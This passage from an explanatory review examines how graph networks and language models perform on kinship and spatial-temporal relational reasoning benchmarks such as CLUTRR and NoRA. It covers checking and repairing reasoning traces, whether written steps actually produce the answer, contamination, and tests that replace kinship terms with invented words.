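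On problems with six paths of nine links, EpiGNN scored 85% on RCC-8, while the Edge Transformer scored 70% on RCC-8 and only 19% on the Interval Algebra. With eight paths of fifteen links, EpiGNN still scored 74% on RCC-8 and 77% on the Interval Algebra. Guessing would score 13% on RCC-8 and 8% on the Interval Algebra.

This does go beyond family chains, but it again depends on a design choice. EpiGNN works better on these benchmarks when it takes the smaller probability, and better on CLUTRR and GraphLog when it multiplies the probabilities, so the designer needs to know what kind of problem the model will be used for.

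### Facts that lie off the path

Some questions depend on a fact that is not on any path between the two things in the question. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* introduces a benchmark, NoRA, that includes many such questions. In one of its example stories, John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve. The question is how Mary is related to Rome. The path from Mary to Rome goes through John, but it isn't enough to show that Mary lives there, because John could be an adult who lives apart from her. In NoRA's rules, anyone who has a schoolmate is under age, and children who are under age live with their parents. Mary therefore lives in Rome, and this conclusion depends on John's link to Eve, who is not on any path from Mary to Rome.

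In a CLUTRR story, a dead end like the one that leads to Eve would be irrelevant to the answer. A model that learned from CLUTRR to ignore dead ends could therefore make mistakes on NoRA, where they can affect the answer.

Training questions in NoRA need at most two off-path facts, while one of the test sets needs three or more. A separate test set uses deeper derivations, which need more than six steps, and another needs back-and-forth reasoning, with many more steps than there are people or places involved. A model has to name every relation that holds between the two, so a partly correct answer counts as wrong. These are the scores on stories without ambiguous facts:

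| Test questions | Edge Transformer | EpiGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 80% | 54% |
| Deeper derivations | 82% | 72% |
| Back-and-forth reasoning | 10% | 3% |
| Three or more off-path facts | 11% | 5% |

No other model in the comparison scored above 11% on the off-path questions. The researchers left out R5 and NCRL, which can only follow paths, and the Conditional Theorem Provers, which are too slow for so many rules. EpiGNN scored low on familiar questions partly because its original training method assumes one correct relation per question. The researchers had to change that method for NoRA. But this can't explain the Edge Transformer's drop from 80% to 11%.

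The good scores on deeper derivations are less impressive than they look, because deep questions in NoRA tend to need few off-path facts, which makes them easier in that respect. When the researchers compared questions that were otherwise alike, the score of one version of the Edge Transformer fell from above 80% at four steps to between 20% and 60% at six, even though that version had been trained on six-step questions.

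NoRA also has stories with ambiguous facts, for example that Bob lives in either Paris or Rome. On back-and-forth reasoning, one version of the Edge Transformer got 79% with ambiguity and 6% without it, even though ambiguity should make the questions harder. NoRA was designed to block one kind of shortcut, but the researchers found that models were solving most of the ambiguous questions through another kind, without weighing the alternatives.

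The researchers gave all of NoRA's rules and two worked examples to o3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025 and has since replaced with much stronger ones. It was nearly perfect on questions without off-path facts, but got every seven-step question with three off-path facts wrong. Because o3 already had the rules, this suggests it had trouble finding and applying the relevant ones.

In a later version, NoRA v1.1, the generator builds each test question by joining pieces of training questions, so a model that could recombine what it had learned would be able to solve all of them. The models still failed on off-path reasoning. On a companion dataset about diseases, genes and drugs, most models had the same difficulty, but EpiGNN did better than the Edge Transformer on the off-path questions, the reverse of their order on NoRA. The best design seems to depend on the rules as well as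 on the shape of the problem.

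## Checking the steps as well as the answer

A model can reach the right answer by wrong steps. Suppose it is given that Boyd is Jim's father, Frank is Boyd's brother and Brett is Frank's father. It infers that Frank is also Jim's father, and therefore that Brett is Jim's grandfather. The answer is correct, but Frank is Jim's uncle. A test that checks only final answers would count this as correct, just as it would if the model had reached the same answer by counting generations or guessing.

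Many language models write a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. These traces are unusually easy to check in family tests because each step combines two relations into one. A program can look up the pair in the rule table, compare the result with the model's, and confirm that both premises come from the story or an earlier step. Here the table gives "uncle" for a father's brother, so the program flags the step about Frank even though the final answer is right.

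A trace can also follow every rule and still lead to a wrong answer if the model misread the story. And a correct trace may have had no effect on the answer, because the model could have settled on "grandfather" before writing the trace. Checking the steps against the rule table can't detect this. Researchers have to change the steps and see whether the answer changes.

### Training models to write proofs

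In 2020, Gontier and colleagues made an early attempt at checking the steps. They trained small transformers, with 2.5 to 3.5 million parameters, on texts containing a story, a question, a proof and an answer, in that order. In the test, a model received the story and the question and had to write the rest. Some models learned from stories made of stock sentences, and others from stories written by the crowd workers.

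In one example, Florence is Gregorio's sister, Gregorio is Natasha's brother, and Natasha is Betty's granddaughter. The question is how Florence is related to Betty. A proof can draw on four steps:

- A: Gregorio is the brother of Betty's granddaughter, so he is Betty's grandson.
- B: Florence is the sister of Betty's grandson, so she is Betty's granddaughter.
- C: Florence is Gregorio's sister and he is Natasha's brother, so Florence is Natasha's sister.
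- D: Florence is the sister of Betty's granddaughter Natasha, so she is Betty's granddaughter.

The four proof formats use these steps differently:

| Format | Steps, in order |
|---|---|
| Short | A, B |
| Short, reversed | B, A |
| Long | A, C, D |
| Long, reversed | D, C, A |

A short proof contains only the steps needed to reach the answer. A long proof derives every new fact it can until it reaches the answer, so it includes step A even though D doesn't use it. The reversed formats state the answer first and justify it afterwards. A fifth group of models was trained with the word "none" in place of the proof.

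On stories written in stock sentences, models trained with any format except the short one generalised well to chains of up to length 6, including lengths 3 and 5, which were not in the training data, but all had trouble with longer chains. On the crowd workers' prose, accuracy fell steadily as the chains got longer, whatever the format.

Gontier and colleagues counted a proof as valid only if every step followed a rule and every premise came from the story or from another step. Valid proofs were rare at lengths the models hadn't trained on, even at lengths 3 and 5, where many answers were right. On crowd-written stories, most proofs were invalid.

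Models wrote valid proofs more often in the forward formats, but usually answered more accurately after writing reversed proofs. Gontier and colleagues' explanation is that the first step of a proof is easier to get right than the last, and in a reversed proof the first step contains the answer. This also limits what a reversed proof can show, because the model writes from left to right and the steps after the first can't have helped it find the answer.

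On stories in stock sentences, the models that wrote no proof tended to be more accurate than any of the models that wrote a proof first. One possible reason is that a wrong proof misleads the model that wrote it. Gontier and colleagues tested this by supplying the true proof. Every proof-trained model then beat the no-proof model on chains of length 2 to 6, and on crowd-written stories they also beat it on longer chains. So the models did use a good proof, but the supplied proof already contained the answer, which a model could have copied without following the steps.

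The first explanation requires the answer to depend on the proof, but Gontier and colleagues also raised the possibility that it doesn't. Since models can answer so well without a proof, those that write one may compute the proof and the answer separately, which would give readers "a false sense of explainability". A tester could distinguish the two explanations only by comparing how often the answer is correct after a valid proof and after an invalid one, because average accuracy and average validity don't show whether correct answers go with valid proofs.

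Model size did not seem to be the obstacle. A 145-million-parameter model that wrote short reversed proofs did no better than the 2.5-million-parameter model that wrote no proofs. Fine-tuning GPT-2, already trained on a large amount of text, helped on crowd-written stories, but hardly at all with short forward proofs.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, measured both the validity of the steps and the accuracy of the answers, though with mazes instead of families. They trained transformers of about 380 million parameters to write out a trace of the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving a path through the maze. On mazes that needed traces as long as those in training, the model solved 68%, and 88% of its correct paths came after a valid trace. On the longest mazes it solved 16%, and only 52% of the correct paths came after a valid trace. A single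 error makes a trace invalid, and these traces run to thousands of symbols, so an invalid trace could still have been mostly right.

In their next experiment, they trained a model on traces that belonged to other mazes, so the steps had no connection to the problem. It solved 83% of mazes of one type, compared with 80% for the model trained on the correct traces and 10% for a model trained on solutions alone. Writing something before the answer evidently helped a great deal, even when it was about a different maze. So if a model scored higher on a family-relation test with traces than without them, that would not show that the reasoning in the traces caused the gain.

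### Finding and repairing wrong steps

Chen and Ma took up step-checking again in July 2026, using much larger language models that had not been trained specifically on CLUTRR. Their system, *Reason Popper-ly*, checks a model's trace against a rule table, corrects the first wrong step and has the model continue from there.

The prompt requires the model to number its steps, mark each one as stated in the story or inferred, and list the earlier steps each inference uses, which makes extraction fairly mechanical. For every inference from two earlier steps, the program first reverses relations where necessary so that they point along the chain, so the "son" in Jim's story becomes "father". It then records the two relations and the result.

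To learn the rule table, Chen and Ma collected such triples from traces about two-relation stories. They labelled a triple as a positive example if its trace gave the right answer and as a negative example otherwise. Short stories suit this method because they require only one composition, so the answer is a good guide to whether that step was right. In a longer trace, one mistake would turn all the correct steps around it into negative examples. Chen and Ma then used Popper, an inductive logic programming system, to search for a set of rules that fitted the examples.

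Chen and Ma compared the learned rules with the benchmark's own table and added any missing ones. The finished checker is therefore as good as CLUTRR's rules regardless of how much Popper learned, so the results below are not evidence that a system can discover the whole table from traces. Mohsenvand, whose network learned its table from answers alone, draws the same distinction.

When a step disagrees with the table, the program assigns it to one of four types. In Jim's family they would look like this:

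- Wrong rule: the model has the right two relations but combines them wrongly, for example by concluding that a father's brother is a father.
- Missing inversion: the model forgets to turn a relation around. It takes "son" from the sentence about Boyd and Jim, reasons that a son's brother is a son, and concludes that Frank is Jim's son.
- Reversed direction: the model gives the inverse of the right result, and calls Brett Jim's grandson.
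- Hallucinated premise: the model uses a relation that is not in the story or in any earlier step.

The program replaces the wrong relation with the one from the table and deletes everything after it. The model rewrites the rest with the diagnosis in its prompt, and the process repeats until the program finds no violations. The model then answers, given the repaired trace. If the table has no entry for a pair of relations, the program doesn't change that step.

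Chen and Ma compared this with two alternatives. In one, the model wrote a single trace without any checking. In the other, it only extracted the facts, and a program composed them with the same rule table.

| Model | Unchecked trace, lengths 2–3 | Unchecked trace, lengths 8–10 | Program composes, lengths 8–10 | Repaired trace, lengths 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39% | 19% | 33% | 42% |
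| Qwen 3.5 4B | 57% | 19% | 47% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 66% | 14% | 42% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87% | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89% | 60% | 70% | 75% |

Repair helped every model at every chain length. On short chains, having a program compose the extracted facts worked about as well for most models, but on the longest chains repair was 5 to 21 points better. The program fails if the extraction misses one link, but a model writing its own trace still has the story to work from and may recover the missing fact.

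The comparison favours repair in two ways. A model whose trace is repaired can rewrite part of it, perhaps several times, while the unchecked model gets one attempt. Having the model rewrite from a random step, without the table, would show how much the extra attempts help. Repair also imposes the benchmark's conventions. If a model reasons that Chester's son's grandfather could be Chester's father-in-law, the program changes this to "father" and the model gains a mark, although its original step was reasonable.

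Wrong rules were the most common type of error in the three small models, at 43% to 49% of the errors found. In the two larger models, missing inversions were the most common, at 75% in GPT-5.4 and 78% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, while wrong rules made up 16% and 4%. The larger models seem to have known most of the rule table but to have had trouble keeping track of who was related to whom. Even Jim's short story requires two inversions, so a long chain gives a model many chances to miss one.

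Hallucinated premises accounted for at most 2% of errors in any model, and Chen and Ma conclude that inventing premises is not the main problem on this benchmark. That may be true of outright invention, but the percentages cover only the errors that the check can find. A model can pass the check if it misreads a sentence, writes down the wrong relation as a stated fact and then composes it correctly. GPT-5.4 still got 30% of the longest chains wrong when a program did the composing, which suggests that such cases are common.

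### How reliable is each step?

The formula p<sup>k−1</sup> assumes that each composition has the same success rate p and that errors never cancel out. Under these assumptions, GPT-5.4's score at each chain length also gives an estimate of p. For example, chains of lengths 8 to 10 need eight compositions on average. The unchecked model got 59.9% of these chains right, so the estimate of p is the eighth root of 0.599, or about 0.938.

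| Lengths | Average compositions | Accuracy, unchecked trace | p | p when a program composes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1.5 | 89.2% | 0.927 | 0.952 |
| 4–5 | 3.5 | 78.1% | 0.932 | 0.940 |
| 6–7 | 5.5 | 68.2% | 0.933 | 0.941 |
| 8–10 | 8 | 59.9% | 0.938 | 0.956 |

The fourth column is steady. A constant failure rate of about 7% per step would produce much the same decline as the fall from 89% to 60%, so the fall need not mean that the model handles each step worse in longer chains. The scores don't show the sudden drop expected if the model had memorised chains. It is less clear which lengths are new to GPT-5.4, since nobody outside OpenAI knows which family puzzles its training included.

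The formula doesn't fit every model so well. Llama's scores imply a success rate per composition of 0.54 at lengths 2 to 3 and 0.81 at lengths 8 to 10. If each composition succeeded 54% of the time, the model would solve fewer than 1% of the longest chains, but it solved 19%. It probably got many of them right by guessing or using a shortcut. GPT-5.4 could have done some of this too. Its 60% on the longest chains is close to the estimated 56% accuracy of counting generations, and only the errors in its traces suggest that it did something better.

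The value of p can be steady even when composing never fails. The last column applies the formula to GPT-5.4's scores when the program did all the composing without error. The true reliability of composition was then 1, yet the formula gives 0.94 to 0.96. Any source of error that grows with the number of facts will look like unreliable composition. If GPT-5.4 composed perfectly but read each fact correctly only 94.5% of the time, it would score 87%, 78%, 69% and 60% in the four groups, all within three points of its actual scores.

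The other results give a rough breakdown of the errors. On the longest chains, GPT-5.4 lost 40 points with an unchecked trace. Using a program to compose the relations recovered about 10 of those points, and repairing the trace recovered 15. The remaining 25 or more must come from misread facts, steps the table doesn't cover, and sensible answers marked wrong because they don't match the label.

Ambiguous labels could matter a good deal, since a chain with more compositions has more chances to include one with several possible answers in real kinship. Gemma 3 27B correctly answered all 330 strictly unambiguous questions in *Less but Sufficient* when it received the story's facts directly. These questions are all of length 2 and use the easiest rules in the table, but the results suggest that a single composition can fail much less than 7% of the time when the facts are clear and only one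 answer is possible.

The calculation also can't distinguish occasional slips from missing rules. Suppose a model always fails on a few rules, and those rules make up 7% of the compositions in the test. Its accuracy would decline with length in almost the same way as if it knew every rule but slipped at random 7% of the time. To tell the two apart, a tester can sort the errors by rule and run each question several times. A missing rule should produce the same mistake every time, while slips should be scattered.

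Both assumptions behind the formula have exceptions. Errors sometimes cancel out in family chains. If a model mistakes someone's father for their mother, the error has no effect when the next person is the parent's brother, who is an uncle either way. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of traces on mathematics and science questions, found that most wrong steps reasoning models write do not contribute to the final answer. If a third of GPT-5.4's errors were harmless, its true failure rate per step would be about 10%, not 7%.

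The other assumption is that p stays the same throughout. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Akshit Sinha (not CLUTRR's Koustuv Sinha), Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this by having language models keep a running total of numbers. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, which the researchers showed by inserting errors into the history. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this weakness. GPT-5.4's estimates show no decline, though ten relations may be too few to reveal one.

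Small differences in p matter more as chains get longer. Accuracy falls to one half after about ten compositions when p is 0.93, but after 34 when p is 0.98. A benchmark that stops at ten relations will therefore understate the difference between two such models.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Writing steps can raise accuracy on family questions. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) gave models kinship problems in which invented words with stated definitions replaced "parent", "sibling" and "married". When allowed up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B got 85% right, 45 percentage points more than with reasoning switched off. But the maze experiment with swapped traces shows why such a gain doesn't establish that the model used the content of its steps.

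Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested that more directly in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026). Each of their questions was a chain of two to six facts about invented names, in which one thing was the such-and-such of another. The model had to follow the chain and write down each name it reached. This is simpler than a family test because the model only has to look up the next name, not combine two relations into a third.

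The researchers ran the model a second time on a prompt with one fact changed, so that one step led to a different name. They then copied the network's internal activity at that step into the original run, without editing the text of the trace. If the model used the step, its final answer should change to the one that follows from the new name. The researchers knew in advance what that answer would be.

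For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed as predicted in 77% of cases. The rate was about 11% when activity was copied into a random place, and 83% when the original fact was altered inside the network, which is roughly the highest rate the method could be expected to produce. So this model used most of the steps it wrote. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used fewer, and its rate fell from 68% on chains of two facts to 30% on chains of six. All these figures come from runs in which the model answered correctly, so on the longest chains the smaller model often reached the right answer without relying on the steps it wrote.

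Editing the text gave a higher figure for Qwen3-4B, 88%, and the gap was largest, at 20 points, on the easiest chains. Most tests of this kind edit the text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane argue that this overstates how much models depend on their steps, because an edited trace is visibly inconsistent with the prompt and the model may react to the inconsistency.

*Reason Popper-ly* also edits text, and Chen and Ma acknowledge that their method only works if the trace influences the answer. Their gains show that it does to some extent. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that it does not always do so. They edited checklists, queries and program traces that models had written before making a decision, in tasks where a fixed rule determines which decision should follow from them. Models followed edits that spoiled a correct structure more reliably than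 edits that corrected a wrong one. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an answer that matched its own trace of a computer program 74% of the time, but its answer matched an edited trace only 17% of the time. It could apparently work out the result from the program itself, and it ignored what the edited trace implied.

In a repaired family trace, however, the last step usually states the relation that the question asks for, so the model can copy it and ignore the rest. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, found that most of the benefit of a trace comes from its last line in questions that combine facts from several documents. For two Qwen3 models, providing only the last line gave scores within two points of those with the full trace, while removing only that line lowered scores by 3 to 9 points. If CLUTRR traces work the same way, the higher scores after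 repair show that models use a corrected conclusion, but provide little evidence about whether they use the steps that lead to it.

The trace's influence on the answer also depends on how the model receives it. Li and colleagues changed the documents after a model had written its trace, so that the trace supported the wrong answer. On one dataset, gpt-oss-20b followed the new evidence in 24% of cases when it continued from the trace as its own thinking, and in 78% when it received the same trace as part of a new request. Testers who edit traces should therefore report which arrangement they used, because the same model can look dependent on its steps in one and fairly independent in the other.

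Training a model only on final answers doesn't reliably make its steps sound. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models only for correct final answers to arithmetic problems and questions about invented families and friends. During training, the models' traces on other questions came to contain more of the correct intermediate answers. Valmeekam and colleagues saw the reverse in one of their maze models. Similar training raised its accuracy from 56% to 89%, but the share of valid traces among its correct solutions fell from 81% to 43%. The measures differ, since a trace can contain the right intermediate answer and still include a false step, but neither result would justify checking only the final answers.

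Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) found in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* that a model's steps can be wrong when its answer is right, and vice versa. They trained small models on questions about which events overlapped in time, deliberately pairing wrong steps with correct answers. When asked where a man worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966, one of these models cited his job at an air force college in 1959, then correctly named the History Museum of Armenia. Wrong steps did not consistently lower accuracy, and correct steps led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems.

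A family-relation test could combine the strengths of these experiments. In Jim's case, a tester could let the model write that Boyd is Jim's father and that Brett is Boyd's father, change the second "father" to "brother", and stop the trace there. The rule table then gives "uncle", which the model can't copy from the last line because it still has to combine the two relations. An answer of "uncle" would show that the model used the altered step. "Grandfather" would be harder to interpret, since the model may have ignored its written steps or detected the mistake by checking the story. Changing the network's internal activity instead of the text, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did, would leave no written mistake to detect.

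## Testing language models that already know family words

The length split works only if the tester controls everything the model learns about families. Sinha and colleagues trained a graph network only on chains of two and three relations, so any success on a chain of ten had to come from those short chains. A language model has already read a lot of text in which people describe their relatives, explain what a great-aunt is and write out family histories. If it solves a chain of ten relations, it may well have learned the rules, but nobody can tell whether it learned them from short chains. The tester also doesn't know which chains are new to the model.

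BERT and GPT-2 had already partly learned family words before earlier experiments trained them further on CLUTRR stories. This prior knowledge matters more for current models, which are usually tested without any training on the task.

### What the model may have seen

It is fair for a model to know in advance that a father's brother is an uncle. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* deliberately uses everyday rules that people and language models already accept as plausible. But when a model already knows the rules, the test measures only whether it can apply them, not whether it can learn them from examples.

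Contamination is a more serious problem. It means the test questions and answers were in the model's training data, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. CLUTRR's stories, labels and generator have been public for years, and *Less but Sufficient* lists possible contamination among its limitations.

The usual remedy is to generate new problems. Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025), in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, recommend program-generated benchmarks because a program can produce many cases that no model has seen. A model can't answer a question about a new family with new names by recalling the answer to an old question.

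Using new families is less effective against memorised chains, because a new story about three relations almost certainly repeats one of the 236 possible chains of that length. A model is much less likely to have memorised a given long chain, because there are so many of them. New families also don't remove the model's general knowledge of kinship, so they can't restore the original meaning of the length split.

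### Finding the path before reasoning about it

The widest set of language-model scores on CLUTRR comes from Zhang and colleagues, who were testing a method called Path-of-Thoughts. In Jim's case, the language model would first turn the story into a small graph linking Frank to his father Brett and his brother Boyd, and Boyd to his son Jim. In the same request, it would also identify the two people in the question. An ordinary search program then lists every path between those two people, following links in either direction. Here it would find only one path, from Jim through Boyd and Frank to Brett. Finally, either the language model or a logic program with hand-written kinship rules works out the relation along each path.

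In the last stage on CLUTRR, the language model receives only the extracted path, not the story. Leaving out the story removes distractions, but it also prevents the model from correcting a relation it misread earlier.

The test had about 1,050 questions, written in the crowd workers' prose, with chains of 2 to 10 relations. The scores below are from the latest version of the 2024 paper. "Asked directly" means the prompt had instructions but no examples, and "step by step" means it had worked examples of reasoning.

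| Model and release date | Asked directly | Step by step | Path, then model | Path, then rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 31.2% | 35.6% | 35.1% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 45.9% | 53.0% | 57.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B (April 2024) | 24.2% | 52.8% | 56.3% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 45.5% | 57.6% | 61.9% | 67.7% |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 58.4% | 61.0% | 58.5% | 65.9% |
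| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 47.9% | 57.4% | 67.7% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort (August 2025) | 28.6% | 55.2% | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5, medium effort (August 2025) | 73.2% | 70.2% | 71.5% | 72.3% |

For comparison, Mohsenvand quotes 56.3% for Llama 3, 57.6% to 61.9% for GPT-4o and 73.2% for GPT-5, but these figures come from different columns of the table. Llama 3 scored 56.3% with the path method and less than half that when asked directly. GPT-5 scored 73.2% when asked directly, but at medium reasoning effort, which lets the model think at some length before replying.

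The two GPT-5 rows are the most useful for judging contamination. If GPT-5 had memorised the answers, it should have been able to give them without much reasoning, yet at minimal effort it got only 28.6% right, about half of what counting generations should score. Zhang and colleagues reworded the input slightly, removing the brackets around names and adding a question such as "How should x address y?", which might have interfered with recall. Even so, widespread memorisation of the answers looks unlikely.

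The same rows show why a low score on a direct question is weak evidence that a model lacks the rules. The model's accuracy rose from 29% to 73% when it thought for longer, but its knowledge of kinship can't depend on how long it thinks. Any published score therefore needs the effort setting next to it. A model may also write out steps when asked directly. On a separate test about the positions of objects, GPT-4o's direct answers averaged 197 tokens, not far below the 235 it wrote when prompted to reason step by step.

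Narrowing the story to a path helped most of the models that didn't reason much by themselves. When Zhang and colleagues left out the search for a path, GPT-4o's score fell from 61.9% to 50.7% when the model did the reasoning. With a logic program doing the reasoning, the score fell by only half a point, since irrelevant facts rarely change a program's answer. GPT-5 at medium effort gained nothing from the method.

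The scores in the last column are surprisingly similar. When a program composes the relations, very different models, from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all score between 65% and 68%, and GPT-5 scores only 72%. Composition errors can't explain the shortfall. Either all these models have trouble with the same sentences, or the stories and labels themselves are at fault. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge finding wrong and incomplete labels in their data. The GPT-3 system described earlier, whose hand-written rules they reused, scored 91% on stories from the corrected version of the benchmark.

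The scoring was also generous, because a method could return several relations and got credit if any of them matched the label. This favours methods that follow several paths. With GPT-4o and the logic program, following only the shortest path lowered accuracy from 73% to 63% on the 175 stories where the system had found two paths. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that a second path can make up for a misread fact, but some of the difference may come from having two guesses.

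### Clear facts and a single right answer

Jwa and colleagues tested language models on CLUTRR questions, replacing each story with only the facts on the path between the two people, in order and in one plain sentence each. The chains had 2 to 8 relations. The researchers gave a sample of 264 questions to three models that reason before they answer. Qwen3-32B correctly answered all 133 questions that avoid CLUTRR's ambiguities about step-relatives and in-laws, while GPT-5 and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 missed one each. On the other 131 questions, all three scored between 84% and 86%.

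These results, published in November 2026, show that models from 2025 could compose family relations almost without error when the questions were unambiguous. However, the 133 questions probably over-represent shorter chains, because long chains are more likely to need one of the ambiguous rules.

When GPT-5 could reply that the facts were insufficient, it did so on 74% of the ambiguous questions, which is reasonable when Orville could be either a father or a father-in-law. It also did so on 32% of the supposedly unambiguous questions, most of which still depend on assuming that siblings share both parents. That dependence may partly explain why it loses marks on them.

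Jwa and colleagues then added CLUTRR's conventions and its sixteen rules to a similar prompt. GPT-5's accuracy on the whole sample rose from 44.7% to 89.0%, so it evidently had no trouble applying the benchmark's rules once the prompt included them. If the rule table was in its training data, GPT-5 wasn't using it by default, which is another small piece of evidence against contamination.

Models that answer without reasoning did far worse on the same kind of input. Seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters averaged 56% across all 4,361 questions, and the best got 73%. Shuffling the facts without changing their content lowered these models' scores by 5 to 25 points. A person applying rules on paper might take longer with shuffled facts but would reach the same answer. So the smaller models seem to rely partly on the facts being in a convenient order when they have to answer at once.

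### New families for DeepSeek-R1

New families are easy to generate, but the answer format can make a test's results unreliable. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated families of 10, 20 and 40 people and described each family in shuffled sentences such as "P1 is P9's mother", which stated only who was whose mother, father, son or daughter. In one task, the model had to decide whether each person had a sister. In the others, it had to find every grandson, every aunt or every "paternal great aunt" and write the answer as a square grid of zeros and ones, with a row and a column for each person.

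The table gives the average F1 score over 100 problems. F1 is 1 for a perfect answer and falls when the model misses relatives or lists incorrect ones.

| Task | DeepSeek-R1, 10 people | DeepSeek-R1, 20 people | DeepSeek-R1, 40 people | GPT-4o, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a sister | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Grandsons | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Aunts | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Paternal great-aunts | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |

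DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was among the first openly available models trained to reason at length, and it outperforms GPT-4o by a wide margin. In the trace that So and colleagues print, it lists everyone's children, infers that two people must be a couple because they have the same four children, and rechecks its work several times. It states a plan for finding grandsons only after it has done much of the work.

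For 40 people, the grandson grid has 1,600 entries, and So and colleagues found that the output often broke off before it was complete. An incomplete or malformed grid scored zero, so the zeros at this size don't mean that the model couldn't identify grandsons. The sister task needs only 40 entries, and DeepSeek-R1 still scored 0.89 on it in families of the same size. Finding a grandson takes no more compositions than finding a sister, so the difference must come from the length of the reasoning and the answer. GPT-4o's 0.07 for grandsons in small families probably has a similar cause, since GPT-4o is unlikely to have lacked the concept of a grandson.

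So and colleagues attribute the low great-aunt scores to the relation's complexity, but the cause may be their definition. Their formula for a paternal great-aunt covers the sisters of either grandfather. In ordinary English, the term means a great-aunt on the father's side, which includes the father's mother's sisters but not the mother's father's sisters. If great-aunts were equally common in every branch and the prompt didn't explain the formula, a model that followed the ordinary meaning perfectly would score only 0.5. DeepSeek-R1's score hardly changed between 10 and 20 people, which fits a mismatch in definitions better than difficulty with complexity.

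### Putting the rules in the prompt

Another way to deal with prior knowledge is to choose rules that few people talk about and give every model the full composition table in the prompt. Khalid and colleagues did this with the spatial and temporal problems that two of them had built to test graph networks. They used numbers to name the regions, the periods of time and the relations between them. The model had only to apply the table and reply with the number of the right relation.

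OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, was the strongest model in the comparison. These are its scores on paths of nine links:

| Number of paths to combine | Regions | Periods of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 78% |
| 2 | 48% | 44% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% |

Guessing would score about 13% and 8%. Each measured score comes from only 50 questions, so a score near 50% could be off by about 14 points, but the decline is much larger.

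The single-path row is the closest equivalent to a CLUTRR question, and its result is encouraging. With eight compositions, a score of 90% corresponds to a success rate of nearly 99% per step, on rules that the model had to take from the prompt. But the score may overstate the model's ability, because some paths repeat the relation "equal to" several times and contain at most one other relation, which is then the answer. Khalid and colleagues found that o3-mini had discovered this shortcut without any training on the task.

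When there are several paths, the model also has to combine the possibilities each path leaves open, and Khalid and colleagues conclude that o3-mini did this only superficially. Language models without reasoning scored close to chance on all but the smallest problems. Training them on tens of thousands of examples helped considerably, but much of the gain again came from the "equal to" shortcut. EpiGNN, which had to learn the composition table from examples, did far better than any of these models.

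By early 2025, a reasoning model could follow an unfamiliar rule table along a single path quite reliably. This is better evidence that the model applies rules than a high score on family stories, where it might only be repeating familiar phrases. It doesn't show how the same model would handle family relations without the familiar words.

### Invented words for familiar relations

Pashby tested exactly that in September 2026. The experiment used 500 small families, each described once in ordinary words and once in invented words whose meanings the prompt spelled out. This is one of the matched pairs:

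| | Ordinary words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | – | nuk(x, y): x is y's parent; wug(x, y): x and y are siblings; tor(x, y): x is married to y |
| Facts | Ben is a parent of Eric; Julia and Ben are siblings | nuk(Ben, Eric); wug(Julia, Ben) |
| Sex | Julia is female, Ben and Eric are male | the same |
| Question | How is Julia related to Eric? | the same |
| Answer | aunt | aunt |

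The family, the question and the answer are identical in the two versions, and both require the rule that a parent's sister is an aunt. A model that used only the relations should do equally well on both. The invented words also change meaning between problems. In another pair, "wug" means "parent", so a model can't rely on a fixed translation.

The fifteen possible answers covered grandchildren, aunts and uncles, nieces and nephews, cousins, great-aunts and great-uncles, and relatives by marriage. Four models answered first without visible reasoning, then with up to 512 tokens for reasoning.

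| Model | Ordinary, no reasoning | Invented, no reasoning | Gap in points | Ordinary, 512 tokens | Invented, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 35.6 | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 26.6 | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 12.0 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 5.4 | 96.8% | 95.4% |

Without reasoning, every model did worse on the invented words, and chance can't explain the difference. Gemma 4 26B solved 135 families only in ordinary words and two only in invented ones. For Qwen3.8-Max the numbers were 32 and five, and most of its gap came from questions about great-aunts and great-uncles. When Pashby left out those 66 questions, Qwen3.8-Max scored 98.6% on ordinary words and 97.2% on invented ones, a difference that could be due to chance. For the other three models, most of the gap remained.

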